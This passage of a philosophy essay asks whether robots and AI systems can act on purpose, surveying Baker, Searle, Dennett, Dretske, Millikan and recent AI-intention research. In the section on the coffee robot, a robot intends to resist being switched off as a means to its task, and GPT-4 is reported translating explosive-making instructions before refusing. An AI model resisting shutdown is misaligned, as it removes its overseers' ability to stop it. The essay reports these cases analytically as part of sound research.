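The step robot stores a recipe and carries out its steps, but by Pollack's standard it has no plan, because nothing in it corresponds to adding salt as a way of seasoning soup. It would add its 8 g of salt at minute 20 even if somebody had deleted every other step.

### Programs with beliefs, desires and intentions

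Some programmers have tried to build the missing attitudes in. *Planning Agents* describes a family of designs that give a program beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (its plans), and names PRS, from 1987, as the first working example. AgentSpeak, a programming language that Anand Rao based on such systems in 1996, shows how they work. The programmer writes a library of recipes, each with a triggering event, a condition and a list of steps. One might have the trigger "new goal: season the soup", the condition "the stock holds 5 g of salt" and the steps "add 3 g, then stir". The program then repeats a cycle:

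1. It updates its beliefs from its sensors. Each new belief or goal counts as an event.
2. It takes an event, finds the recipes with a matching trigger, and discards any whose condition its beliefs don't satisfy.
3. It adds one of the remaining recipes to its intentions, which are the recipes it has started and not yet finished.
4. It carries out the next step of one intention. That step may be an action or a new goal, which becomes an event in its turn.

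Labelling part of a program a desire doesn't make it one. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised colleagues for giving parts of their programs names like "understand". He suggested that they use a name like "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that the part implemented understanding. If a programmer replaced "season the soup" with "G0034" throughout the library, the program would run exactly as before.

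How a program uses a goal is better evidence than what the goal is called. In basic AgentSpeak, a goal is an event that sets off a recipe, and the program treats the goal as achieved when the recipe's last step is done, even if the hopper was empty and no salt fell. This kind of "desire" is a trigger. Other versions also store a description of the result, check whether it holds, and try a different recipe if it doesn't. That test for success makes the "desire" a goal rather than a trigger. But the goal still comes from a user or from a recipe the programmer wrote, and the program doesn't treat one failure as worse than another.

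The "intentions" in these programs are rather better named. The program sticks with a recipe it has started instead of reconsidering everything at each step, and Bratman emphasised this as one of the features of intention.

### Why Baker thought computers can't act

In 1981 the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued that no program could supply an intention. Berkich sets out the argument and strengthens its third premise to match Baker's conclusion:

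1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines necessarily lack such a perspective.
4. So machines cannot be agents.

Baker took premise 1 to be almost obvious. Premise 2 relies on Héctor-Neri Castañeda's view that to intend something is to be disposed to think, with endorsement, "I shall do it". No name or description can replace the "I". Oedipus can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is demanding his own capture. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag. He stopped to fix his own bag only when he realised that he was that shopper. Baker added that a being with this first-person perspective can also think of its thoughts as its own.

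For premise 3, Baker argued that a computer only transforms discrete input by specifiable rules, and that no amount of third-person information forces a shift to first-person knowledge. On this view, a log entry such as "unit 12 is spilling salt" would not amount to the knowledge that "I am spilling salt". Baker concluded that computers can't lie, make promises, or even try to avoid mistakes, since trying to avoid mistakes means intending to conform to a rule.

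Berkich's reply has two parts, one of which is directed at premise 2. Davidson's account of intention doesn't mention "I". It requires a belief that by doing A the agent will do B, but that belief could be about the agent without the agent thinking of itself as "I", and a machine can represent itself in that way. Berkich adds that a caveman escaping a sabre-toothed tiger would lose precious seconds if he had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it.

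The caveman example doesn't quite refute Castañeda, who required only a disposition to have the thought. The caveman may have that disposition even if he is too busy to exercise it. The appeal to Davidson is stronger, because it shows that premise 2 depends on one theory of intention among several.

Berkich also complains that Baker pictures every machine as a kind of toy car whose route depends on notches cut in a plastic disc. Modern machines get information from sensors, learn by trial and error, and even write their own programs. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity received destinations from mission control but built maps and chose their own routes around obstacles. This is a fair objection to the claim that a machine can use only what its programmer gave it. It doesn't answer Baker's point about the first person, though, because a map of nearby rocks is third-person information too.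 Berkich doesn't claim that it does, and he calls what the rovers do "intention-formation of the crudest sort." He accepts that it takes further argument to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires.

Baker later distinguished two kinds of first-person perspective. The robust kind requires a concept of oneself, and only persons have it. The rudimentary kind requires no such concept and is enough for minimal agency, which infants and many animals have. For example, a dog digs in a particular spot because it wants the bone buried there. It acts from its own perspective without having to think about itself.

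The rating robot's reasoning looks much like the dog's: aim for 8 g, this pot holds 5 g, so add 3 g. Both start from where the agent is and what it detects, and neither needs the word "I". But Baker's examples of minimal agents are all living creatures, and Berkich only suggests extending the idea to machines. The obvious difference is that the dog wants the bone. On Baker's revised view, then, whether a machine can act intentionally depends less on self-consciousness and more on whether it can want something.

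Baker also came to reject a common reason for saying that it can't. She later argued that being made for a purpose doesn't make artefacts inferior to natural objects, and that genetically engineered viruses and living batteries blur the line between the two. Her argument is a problem for anyone who defends premise 4 of the soup argument only by pointing out that the robot has makers.

### The coffee robot

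Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, complain that belief-desire-intention frameworks usually take intention as given rather than explaining it. They offer a definition that can apply to systems that learn. An agent intended to cause an outcome o by doing a if, had some other action a′ been guaranteed to cause o as well, a′ would have been just as good for the agent. If U gives the expected value to the agent, the condition is

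U(a) ≤ U(a′, with o guaranteed)

Suppose the rating robot's stock contains 5 g of salt and the ideal is 8 g. Adding 3 g scores 0 and adding nothing scores −9. If something guaranteed that the soup would end up with 8 g anyway, adding nothing would also score 0, so the robot intended the soup to hold 8 g. Adding salt also leaves the hopper 3 g lighter, but that is a side effect, because adding nothing would still score −9 if something guaranteed only a lighter hopper. The full definition also requires that the set of outcomes contain nothing superfluous. Otherwise the lighter hopper could count as intended just by being listed with the salty soup.

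Their coffee robot shows how the definition treats means. To fetch coffee, it has to get beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first. It intends each of these steps because it could skip any step whose result was guaranteed. It therefore intends to resist being switched off without needing a separate goal of staying on.

The definition depends on what the agent believes. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Ward and colleagues say that Louis didn't intend this death because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. This explanation doesn't work for the cook whose shaking hand tips salt into the rude guest's soup, since she knows what the salt will do. She never decided to tip the jar, but the definition assumes that there was a decision,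 so it leaves Davidson's problem about the right kind of cause unsolved.

Another version of the definition depends only on whether the agent changes its behaviour when the outcome is guaranteed. Other researchers had trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin wasn't reason enough for it to run there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route, so by this test it intended to get the coin. The step robot fails a kitchen version of the test, because it would still drop its salt at minute 20 even if a device on the pot always corrected the salt in the soup to 8 g.

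The test gave mixed results on the language model GPT-4. When a user asked whether someone having a heart attack should chew aspirin, GPT-4 said to call for help first. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it gave advice about the aspirin, which suggests that it had been trying to get an ambulance called. But GPT-4 also translated some French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user mentioned already knowing how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. More likely, it refused because the extra sentence alerted it to what the text was about, not because it had lost a reason to translate.

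Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from intentional action. In their phrase "just as good for the agent", "good" means only a higher number in the agent's utility function, although the phrase sounds like premise 1. We can use the definition to distinguish the rating robot's aims from its side effects, but not to show that those aims matter to the robot.

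### When is an agent the best explanation?

List thinks that some AI systems may already act intentionally, and that things don't have to matter to a system in a richer sense for it to do so. He takes a desire to be a representation of a target state or a ranking of such states. If treating a system as having beliefs and desires explains what it does much better, that is good evidence that it has them, just as the success of explanations using gravity is evidence for gravity.

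Describing a system's circuits doesn't rule out that it acts on purpose, any more than describing a person's neurons does for a person. List says a system controls its actions only if its goals and representations make the difference to what it does. This means that it would have acted otherwise without them, and that with them it would have acted the same way in similar circumstances. The definition doesn't include consciousness. Many systems act only when someone prompts them, but they can still be agents, since their agency could be dormant in between, like a hibernating animal's.

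List says that a thermostat and a chess computer don't meet this standard for choice-making agents, because we can explain them perfectly well, and perhaps more simply, without mentioning choice. The step robot clearly fails for the same reason. The rating robot probably does too, since a manageable list of triggers could reproduce its choices.

That seems to make agency depend on how large the kitchen is. With enough ingredients and equipment, the list of rules would become unmanageable and the robot would start to count as an agent, although it would still choose steps in the same way. List can reply that explanations are only evidence of agency and don't create it, so the small robot might be an agent that we have no need to treat as one. He also notes a possible objection to his verdict on the chess computer, which is that if we have to use its scoring function to write down the rules,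 we may not have eliminated the choosing.

List's view directly challenges premise 1 of the soup argument. On this view, a sufficiently complex kitchen robot could make soup intentionally even if nothing mattered to it the way supper matters to the cook. Anyone who disagrees needs to explain why acting on purpose requires caring, when so much of what we explain by purposes seems to need only goals and beliefs.

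### How people judge

"On purpose" is an everyday phrase, so ordinary usage may help. In a study published in 1997, the psychologists Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe asked 159 students what it means to say that somebody did something intentionally (reported in Malle and Nelson, *Judging Mens Rea*, 2003). They set aside 20 answers that only gave synonyms. Of the remaining answers, 51% mentioned an intention or decision, 39% a belief, 27% a desire and 23% awareness of what one is doing.

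People also care about skill, although they didn't mention it. In a story given to 141 students, a darts novice hits the triple 20 on his first throw and then misses badly. Most students (77%) agreed that he wanted to hit it, but only 16% said he hit it intentionally. When the story instead had him hit it twice in a row, 55% said the first hit was intentional.

Another 132 students read about David, who tosses a coin to decide whether he and his friends will go to the cinema. If David wanted to go and knew that tails meant going, 81% said he tried to get tails. That fell to 21% if he had only the desire and 31% if he had only the belief. But only 3% said he got tails intentionally if he lacked the skill to control the coin, compared with 76% if he had it.

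These results suggest that the ordinary concept has five parts: desire, belief, intention, awareness and skill. Kitchen robots increasingly have the skill. The desire component gives premise 1 some support, but the studies measured what people mean, not what is true of any agent, and some desires, such as wanting to win an argument about the cinema, have little to do with needs or tastes. Other work in the same series found that people largely agreed on how intentional 20 behaviours were, whether or not they had first read a definition. Chandrashekar's *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* reports two replications, with 46 and 817 people, that supported this finding.

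People explain robots with the same concepts but apply them more cautiously. Bossema, Saunders and Ben Allouch, in *Effects of Robot Body Movements on the Adoption of the Intentional Stance*, describe a study by Marchesi and colleagues in which people saw photographs of a humanoid robot in various scenes and moved a slider towards a mechanical or a mental explanation. People favoured the mechanical explanations by 69.7% to 30.3%. The paper also describes work by de Graaf and Malle, who let people explain behaviour in their own words. When people explained a robot's behaviour, they talked more about its program or programmers, mentioned beliefs more often and mentioned desires less often than when they explained the same behaviour in humans. It seems that many people will readily say that a robot thinks the soup needs salt but hesitate to say that it wants the soup to be good.

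Small changes in a robot's behavior can overcome that hesitation. *A Multi-Category Theory of Intention* (Admoni and Scassellati, 2012) describes an experiment in which a robot cheated at rock-paper-scissors. When it lost but announced "I win!", people tended to think it was broken. When it changed its hand sign after seeing theirs, they were significantly more likely to describe it with active verbs.

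Bossema and colleagues ran an experiment with a robot arm inside a flexible tube, which looked like a pillar and had no face. They showed 108 people videos of it and varied how it moved and whether it reacted as expected. People sometimes explained its behaviour by attributing desires to it, and expressive movements made this more likely when the behaviour was surprising. They did this even though the arm was only playing back sequences that the researchers had programmed for the videos, which made it a step robot in that respect.

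Judgments about whether an action was intentional can also vary for reasons unrelated to what is inside the agent. Knobe and Burra, in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, point to findings that whether people think someone acted intentionally depends partly on whether they think the behaviour was good or bad. If the same robot oversalted two soups by the same process, people might therefore judge the two cases differently because one of the diners had a weak heart.

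Malle and Knobe (2001) say explicitly that they study how people use the concepts of desire and intention, and leave aside what these states really are. Even if nearly everyone agreed that a robot wanted something, we would learn mainly about the people who agreed. Similarly, the 69.7% preference for mechanical explanations isn't evidence that the robot in the photographs didn't act intentionally, because nobody could tell from the photographs how it chose what to do.

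## Borrowed meaning and meaning of one's own

The step robot's memory contains an 8, which stands for 8 g of salt only because a programmer decided that it would. The robot's purpose seems borrowed in the same way, and premise 4 of the soup argument generalises from such cases to the claim that any purpose a programmed machine's steps serve belongs to its makers and users. Most of the debate has been about meaning rather than purpose, but the two are connected, because a robot can hardly have its own purpose of making soup if nothing inside it is about soup except by somebody else's decision.

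### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that programs have only borrowed meaning is about someone following written instructions. Searle (1980) made it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, in response to programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man is served a burned hamburger and storms out without paying. A program with stored information about restaurants could infer that he hadn't eaten it, and some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

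Searle imagines doing the program's job by hand:

1. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese.
2. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing. They call these the script, the story and the questions, but he doesn't know that.
3. He has rules in English for matching the Chinese symbols by shape and passing certain symbols back. The people outside call the rules the program and the symbols he returns the answers.
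4. He gets so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

He still doesn't understand a word of the story. Since he does everything the program does, running the program can't be enough for understanding.

Some critics reply that the man is only one part of a system, which also includes the rules and scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A critic can insist that he now contains a second system that does, but Searle thinks the only reason to believe this is that the inputs and outputs are right. On that basis, his stomach might understand things too, since digestion can be described as information processing.

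In another reply, more relevant to cooking, the computer controls a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols are connected to things in the world. Searle points out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that handling symbols isn't enough by itself. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some that he passes out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and does the same job as before. He concludes that the robot has no mental states that are about anything, and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

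This answer is weaker than the original argument. The man's ignorance shows that he doesn't perceive the kitchen, but not that the robot doesn't. Searle earlier dealt with the larger system by having the man memorise it, but the man can't memorise a camera, an arm or a pot of soup. If a symbol gets its meaning partly from its connection with the salt in the pot, we won't find that meaning by asking what the man knows.

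### What the room shows about recipes

Suppose some of the symbols the man hands out open a valve that adds salt to a soup. He intentionally follows the English rules and writes the symbols, but he doesn't intentionally salt the soup, because he doesn't know there is any soup. He carries out a recipe without knowing it.

If Searle's argument succeeds, running a recipe as a program is not enough for understanding the recipe, even if the soup turns out well. A robot running the program might still understand the recipe, because something else about the robot might supply the understanding. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he says we are machines and we think. He also allows that people could build a thinking machine if it duplicated the brain's power to produce intentionality. Whether a different chemistry could do this is, he says, a question for experiment, like whether photosynthesis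 could work without chlorophyll.

The argument also concerns language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that a robot might have beliefs, desires and a dog's level of consciousness without understanding any language. Such a robot could want the soup to be salty without understanding the word "salt".

Searle comes closest to premise 4 when he explains why people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. He says that our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we naturally talk about them as if they had minds. This is plausible for doors but can't be true of everything people make, because on his own view an artificial brain that worked like ours would have intentionality of its own. So for Searle, as for Baker in her later work, the fact that people made the robot isn't enough to disqualify it.

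### The coin detector in Panama

In the 1980s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued against the distinction between borrowed and original meaning. One of his examples is the coin tester in an American soft-drink machine. A quarter puts the tester into a state Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Q seems to mean "this is a quarter". A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts the tester into Q, and people call that a mistake. But as with Kripke's machines, the tester's physics doesn't determine what counts as an error. The tester counts as a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters and slugs, only because its makers and owners want quarters.

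Now suppose someone ships the device to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so a standard vending machine can't tell the two coins apart. Nothing inside the device has changed, and a quarter-balboa still puts it into the same physical state, but in Panama that is the right result and accepting a US quarter is the mistake.

According to Dennett, what the state means on the device's first day in Panama depends on why the device is there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it to detect quarter-balboas, the device is correct to accept the first one. If it arrived by accident, the state means nothing until somebody notices that the device is useful and starts using it. The same goes for the step robot's 8. If a new owner filled the hopper with sugar and used the robot to make jam, the 8 would stand for 8 g of sugar.

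Many philosophers accept this about coin detectors but not about people. Dennett imagines that Jones, a man who knows horses, is taken to a distant planet and shown a "schmorse", an animal of another species that looks just like a horse. Does Jones wrongly believe he sees a horse, or rightly believe he sees a schmorse? Dennett's opponents think there must be a correct answer, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there may be none, as there may be none for a coin detector that has just arrived in Panama.

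### The robot that guards its sleeping owner

Dennett's other example is a much more capable machine. Suppose someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century and plans to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for about 400 years, and the person can't count on descendants to look after it. A fixed building couldn't move if somebody planned a motorway through its site. The person therefore builds a giant robot to carry the capsule, look for energy and avoid danger.

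Nobody will be awake to supervise the robot, so it has to make its own plans. If other sleepers have had the same idea, it will have to compete or ally with their robots. It will adopt goals that its owner never thought of, some of which may take a century to achieve. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission. But if no artefact can have more than derived intentionality, the robot never really plans or decides anything, and all its goals come from the person asleep inside it.

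Dennett then compares the robot with us. The biologist Richard Dawkins described living things as survival machines that natural selection produced to preserve genes. Our interests can differ from those of our genes, just as the robot's can come to differ from its owner's. But we wouldn't exist if our bodies hadn't helped genes to survive.

This creates a dilemma for premise 4. If anything built to serve another's ends has only derived intentionality, then the cook's intentionality is derived from natural selection, and she has no advantage over the robot. If something built to serve another's ends can still have intentionality of its own, then the robot might have it too, and the robot's origin is no reason to deny that it does.

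Dennett accepts the first option. He says we can call our intentionality real, but it is as derived as the meaning of a map or a book. In his view, a shopping list in someone's head has no more meaning of its own than one on paper. *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars* would instead avoid the dilemma by taking seriously the view that nobody has thoughts about anything. That view wouldn't help the case for the cook either, because it implies that her thoughts aren't about the soup.

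### The intentional stance

If there is no original meaning, it isn't obvious what makes it true that anyone believes anything. Dennett's answer starts from three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone takes the physical stance if they see a worn valve and predict that 80 g of salt will fall. They take the design stance if they predict 8 g at minute 20 because the robot's designers built it to release that amount then. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever makes sense given both.

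The intentional stance works well for the rating robot. It "believes" that the stock holds 5 g of salt and "wants" a high score, so we can predict that it will add 3 g. The stance doesn't work for the step robot, which doesn't add less salt when the stock is already salted, as an agent that wanted good soup would. Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than behaving in ways that this strategy reliably predicts. On his view, if two interpretations predict a system's behaviour equally well, no further fact makes one of them right.

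Keshet answers Dennett much as he answers functionalists, by saying that success in modelling a system doesn't show that its beliefs mean anything to it. Dennett denies that there is any such further fact about what beliefs mean to a system, so this answer restates the disagreement without settling it. Still, most people feel sure that their own thoughts are about particular things, whatever an observer might predict from them, and Dennett has to explain that certainty away.

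### Is our meaning borrowed from natural selection?

*Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist* defines derived intentionality as intentionality that comes at least partly from other intentionality that exists independently of it. So natural selection can give us derived intentionality only if it has intentionality itself. Dennett accepts that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he argues that it is sensitive to reasons, because hearts spread due to their pumping and not the sound of their beat. He concludes that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does. Someone who thinks that intentionality requires representation can reply that ours is original, since natural selection has none for us to borrow.

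In *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa identify four claims in Dennett's work: people lack original intentionality, they have only the derived kind, there is no distinction between the two, and original intentionality does not exist. They argue that he establishes none of these for thoughts. The claims also don't fit together well, since people can't have only one of two kinds if there is no difference between them.

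Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* distinguishes borrowed meaning from mere dependence on history. Nobody had mental images of cars before the car was invented, but such an image doesn't get its meaning from the inventor the way a flag gets its meaning from an agreement. People could agree that a yellow flag means surrender, but they couldn't agree that a certain group of neurons will mean salt, because they have no way to pick out the right neurons. Natural selection shaped the cook's brain without anyone agreeing on what her thoughts would mean.

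This defence works for some robots as well as the cook. Programmers can pick out the memory cell that holds the step robot's 8 and decide what the number in it stands for. If the program subtracts 5 from 8 and stores a 3, the same convention gives the 3 its meaning, although no one thought about that particular 3. But nobody decided what each number in the rating robot's model would stand for, because a fitting procedure adjusted the numbers to match the diners' scores. In *The Boundaries Still Stand*, Aizawa (2010) says explicitly that he and Adams don't assume that machines can't have meaning of their own.

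Another objection to Dennett targets his comparison between natural selection and a designer. A designer's plan explains why a computer has its function. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, argues that selection may not explain our traits in that way. The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks that selection only eliminates organisms. Suppose a mutation gives a kitten sharp teeth, and her brother dies for lack of them. She later has a sharp-toothed kitten. Mutation and inheritance explain that kitten's teeth, which it would have had even if its uncle had lived. Karen Neander replies that selection over many generations does help to explain such traits. Nanay doesn't settle the dispute, but points out that Dennett's comparison depends on Neander being right.

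Even if past selection helps to explain something, that isn't the same as lending it meaning. A shirt may be white partly because its owner avoided spilling coffee that morning, but its whiteness isn't borrowed from the morning's events. Nanay adds that someone who designs a corkscrew settles what that corkscrew is for, whereas the selection of past hearts settles what a present heart is for only if they are things of the same type. It is hard to say what makes them the same type. They needn't have the same shape, since a fish's heart is a single pump while a mammal's has two separate ventricles. Common descent isn't enough, because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg share it without being the same type of thing. And saying that they have the same function assumes what the history was meant to explain. Nanay concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a way that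 ours isn't, but doesn't conclude that computers can't think.

These replies make it much less likely that our meaning is borrowed from natural selection. But they aren't enough to defend premise 4, because they don't address the other half of the dilemma. Suppose the cook learned that a geneticist had designed her embryo to produce a good cook. She would have a maker with a plan, just as the robot does, but nobody would conclude that her thoughts are about salt only because the geneticist decided they would be. So having a designer seems to matter less than how a thing's inner states came to be connected with salt.

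### Functions without a designer

Ruth Millikan explains this connection through the history of selection. She holds that a thing's function is what earlier things of its kind did that explains why such things still exist. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping, not making a noise, led to more hearts. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function, so the account allows for failure without mentioning anyone's wishes.

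Millikan's account can also allow for mistakes in meaning. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, and will swallow a lead pellet tossed past them. We might say that the frog's eye wrongly signalled food, or that it correctly signalled a dark moving patch. To decide, Millikan asks what had to be true for the signal to be useful to the rest of the frog. Snapping helped earlier frogs survive when there was food in front of them, so the signal means food, and it is false when the object is a pellet. The signal's meaning doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the frog.

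A cook's plan for tonight's soup is new, so earlier copies of it can't have given it a function. Millikan's solution is that a mechanism can pass functions on to what it produces. A chameleon's colouring mechanism has the function of matching the animal to its surroundings. When it produces a shade no chameleon has had before, that shade has the function of matching the branch the animal is on. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, defends this solution against Justin Garson's more general theory, which doesn't require a thing with a function to come from a line of copies. On Garson's theory, a connection inside a single brain could acquire a function by outlasting its competitors.

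Millikan's account gives premise 4 some support. The cook's plans and the step robot's instructions both get their functions from something else, but the mechanisms behind the cook's plans are part of her, while the robot's instructions come from other people's plans. On this account, a robot would need an internal mechanism with a suitable history to have purposes of its own.

Many philosophers think the account relies too heavily on history. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact copy of him. If lightning copied the cook this way, the copy would taste the stock, frown and add 3 g of salt. On Millikan's view, none of the copy's thoughts would be about salt, because nothing in it has a history of selection. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has reason to doubt that a robot needs such a history.

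### What set it off, and what wired it up

Fred Dretske took a position between Searle and Dennett. He thought the computers of the 1980s lacked something essential to rational agents, but that a machine could acquire it by learning.

His account relies on the difference between triggering and structuring causes. The triggering cause sets off a movement at a particular moment. The step robot's salt valve, for example, opens because the timer has reached minute 20. The structuring cause explains why that trigger produces that movement and doesn't, say, switch off the heat. In this case, a programmer linked the timer to the valve because the recipe called for salt at minute 20.

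Dretske used the distinction to address a worry about meaning. A voltage in the robot opens the valve whatever the voltage stands for, and the same seems true of a signal in the cook's brain. If so, meaning makes no difference to what anyone does. Jerry Fodor named this fear "epiphobia", and *It Is What You Think* lists Dretske among those who took it seriously. The issue is still debated in the study of the brain. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends the view that what brain states represent helps explain what people can do, against an argument by Frances Egan.

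Dretske's answer is that meaning can do its work as a structuring cause:

1. A state inside a creature indicates something outside it, as the ring of a doorbell indicates that someone is pressing the button. At this stage there are no mistakes. If a short circuit rings the bell, the ring just doesn't indicate a visitor.
2. A certain movement pays off when the outside thing is present, and not otherwise.
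3. Learning therefore makes the state a cause of that movement, and does so because of what the state indicates.
4. From then on, the state has the job of indicating that thing. It means that the thing is there, and it can be wrong.

In the step robot, the programmer takes the place of step 3, so any meaning comes from the programmer. But suppose engineers build a robot that learns when to stir. It has a vibration sensor on the pot and a routine that strengthens whichever connections lead to unburnt soup with the least stirring. At first it stirs at random. After 200 pots, it stirs whenever the pot vibrates the way it does when soup begins to stick.

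| | Step robot adds salt | Learning robot stirs |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering cause | The timer reaches minute 20 | The pot vibrates in a certain way |
| Structuring cause | A programmer linked the timer to the valve | This vibration went with sticking, and stirring then saved the soup |
| Source of the meaning, for Dretske | The programmer | The robot's own learning |

The engineers didn't build the connection between the vibration and the stirring, and may not know it exists. If a noisy fridge later shakes the pot in the same way and the robot stirs, Dretske could say the robot has made a mistake of its own, as well as done something its makers didn't want.

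Dretske said much the same about the robot that guards the sleeper. He told Dennett that people could build a machine that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it from the start. If the engineers copy the learning robot's memory into a second robot, the second will stir at the same moments without having learned anything. Dretske seems committed to the odd conclusion that only the first robot has a state that means the soup is sticking. Millikan's approach might allow the copy to inherit the meaning, since the engineers copied a connection that had survived because it was useful. Dretske couldn't easily accept this, because he denied that creatures can inherit beliefs or concepts.

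### When does the learning end?

Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it has one, because mistakes are possible only after that line. Fodor questioned whether anything marks the end of the learning period. If nothing does, any line is arbitrary, and so is the distinction between a mistake and further learning.

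The noisy fridge would have set off the same state in the robot if it had been in the kitchen during training. So it is unclear why we should say that training taught the robot to detect sticking soup, rather than either sticking soup or a noisy fridge. If it learned to detect either one, it is right to react to the fridge and never makes a mistake.

Dretske can appeal to the reward. Stirring was rewarded during training because soup was sticking, and it wouldn't have been rewarded because of a fridge. That is a good reason to say that the state is about sticking, even if the robot's sensor responds the same way to both. But if soup sticking, the bottom of the pot being too hot and the soup being about to burn always happened together in training, the reward doesn't determine which of them the state is about. Dennett would say that there is no fact about which one it means. If he is right,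 the cook may be in a similar position, though she can at least explain what she meant.

Engineers often train a system, freeze it and then put it to work, so learning stops at an exact moment, as if Fodor's whistle had blown. This provides the boundary Dretske needs between learning and later use, but the makers chose where to put it. If they had trained the robot for another week with the fridge present, it might have learned to ignore the fridge or acquired a state with a different meaning. A robot that never stops learning doesn't depend on its makers in this way, but Fodor's objection then applies in full.

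Dennett added that Dretske shouldn't have limited the account to learning. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to push the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. If trial and error over a lifetime can give a state a meaning, it isn't clear why trial and error over thousands of generations can't. The robot's defender would have more trouble extending this argument to engineers, who build one version after another and keep what works, because engineers usually know what they are looking for. Their intentions help explain which version survives, so the purpose is again at least partly theirs.

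### What language models mean by "salt"

Keshet's case that language models have only derived intentionality relies heavily on how developers train them. A model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in text that people have written. Training scores it on how well it captures statistical patterns in that text, not on understanding or truth. In a model trained only on text, the word "salt" is also linked only to other words. Keshet takes this point from Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols could get meaning if they were connected only to other symbols. Keshet thinks models that also process images or sound do a little better, but they often rely on the text instead of the picture and describe things that aren't there.

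This is a reasonable case against a model that has learned only to predict text. But the measure of success in training doesn't determine what a system acquires. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, with no separate test for understanding or truth, yet it produced cooks who have beliefs about salt. The reports of models neglecting pictures show that the models' connection with the world is unreliable, but they don't show that the connection is absent.

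Keshet also says that models don't sample, or generate their own outputs, during training. That is true while a model learns to predict existing text, but developers now commonly add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is closer to what Dretske described, since an internal state can keep its influence because of the results it led to. But this doesn't show that the model's word "salt" means salt to it. If the scorer rewards recipes that sound good, the model learns what the scorer rewards, without anyone having to taste the food. The case for a connection with salt would be stronger if the score depended on the salt in a real pot.

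Keshet defines intrinsic intentionality as independent of anyone else's interpretation and meaningful to the subject who has it, but it is unclear whether these are one condition or two. The thermometer example doesn't separate them, because a thermometer meets neither. The learning robot might meet only the first. Its vibration state would still have the function of detecting sticking soup if everyone forgot about the robot, but this doesn't establish that sticking soup means anything to the robot.

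The same gap exists for purposes. If Dretske is right, the robot's makers didn't give the vibration its meaning, so premise 4 can't rely on the claim that everything in a machine means only what people decide it means. But the makers did decide that unburnt soup would strengthen the robot's connections. If they had chosen burnt soup instead, the robot would have learned just as readily to leave the spoon alone.

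## Needs and things that matter

If the learning robot would have let soup burn just as readily, unburnt soup doesn't seem to matter to it. Several philosophers think this is why machines don't really act at all. We can find a goal in almost anything. A river, for example, reaches the sea by whatever valley leads there, but nobody calls that the river's purpose, because reaching the sea makes no difference to the river. On this view, a goal belongs to an agent only if success and failure matter to that agent. Otherwise, the outcome is just something that happens, which other people may want.

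Philosophers who argue this way disagree about what it takes for something to matter. Their candidates include life, feeling, a place among other people and the ability to take responsibility.

### The torpedo and its pilot

Hans Jonas thought the missing thing was life. In 1952 he criticised cybernetics, the study of self-correcting systems, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had named in 1948. Such a system measures how far it is from a target and uses the difference to correct itself, like the robot that adds salt a gram at a time until its sensor reads 8 g. Wiener and his colleagues thought this kind of feedback could explain purpose in animals as well as in guided missiles.

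*Naturalized Teleology* (Sachs, 2023) reconstructs Jonas's reply. When a pilot steers a torpedo towards a ship, the purpose is the pilot's and the torpedo is only an instrument. If engineers replace the pilot with a device that reads the sensors and moves the rudder, they add another mechanical part with no purpose of its own. It would be odd if removing the pilot gave the whole torpedo a purpose. Jonas allowed that purpose might require feedback, but he argued that feedback can't be enough because it involves no need, concern or interest.

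Jonas thought that organisms have needs, and that things matter to them, because of metabolism. The cook's body constantly rebuilds itself out of material from outside, and if this stops for long, the cook dies. By contrast, fuel passes through an engine without becoming part of it, and the step robot can be switched off for a year and still exist. An organism exists only as long as it keeps sustaining itself, so it is always at risk of ceasing to exist. According to Hverven (2021), this idea has become a central inspiration for enactivism, which explains minds through the activity of living bodies.

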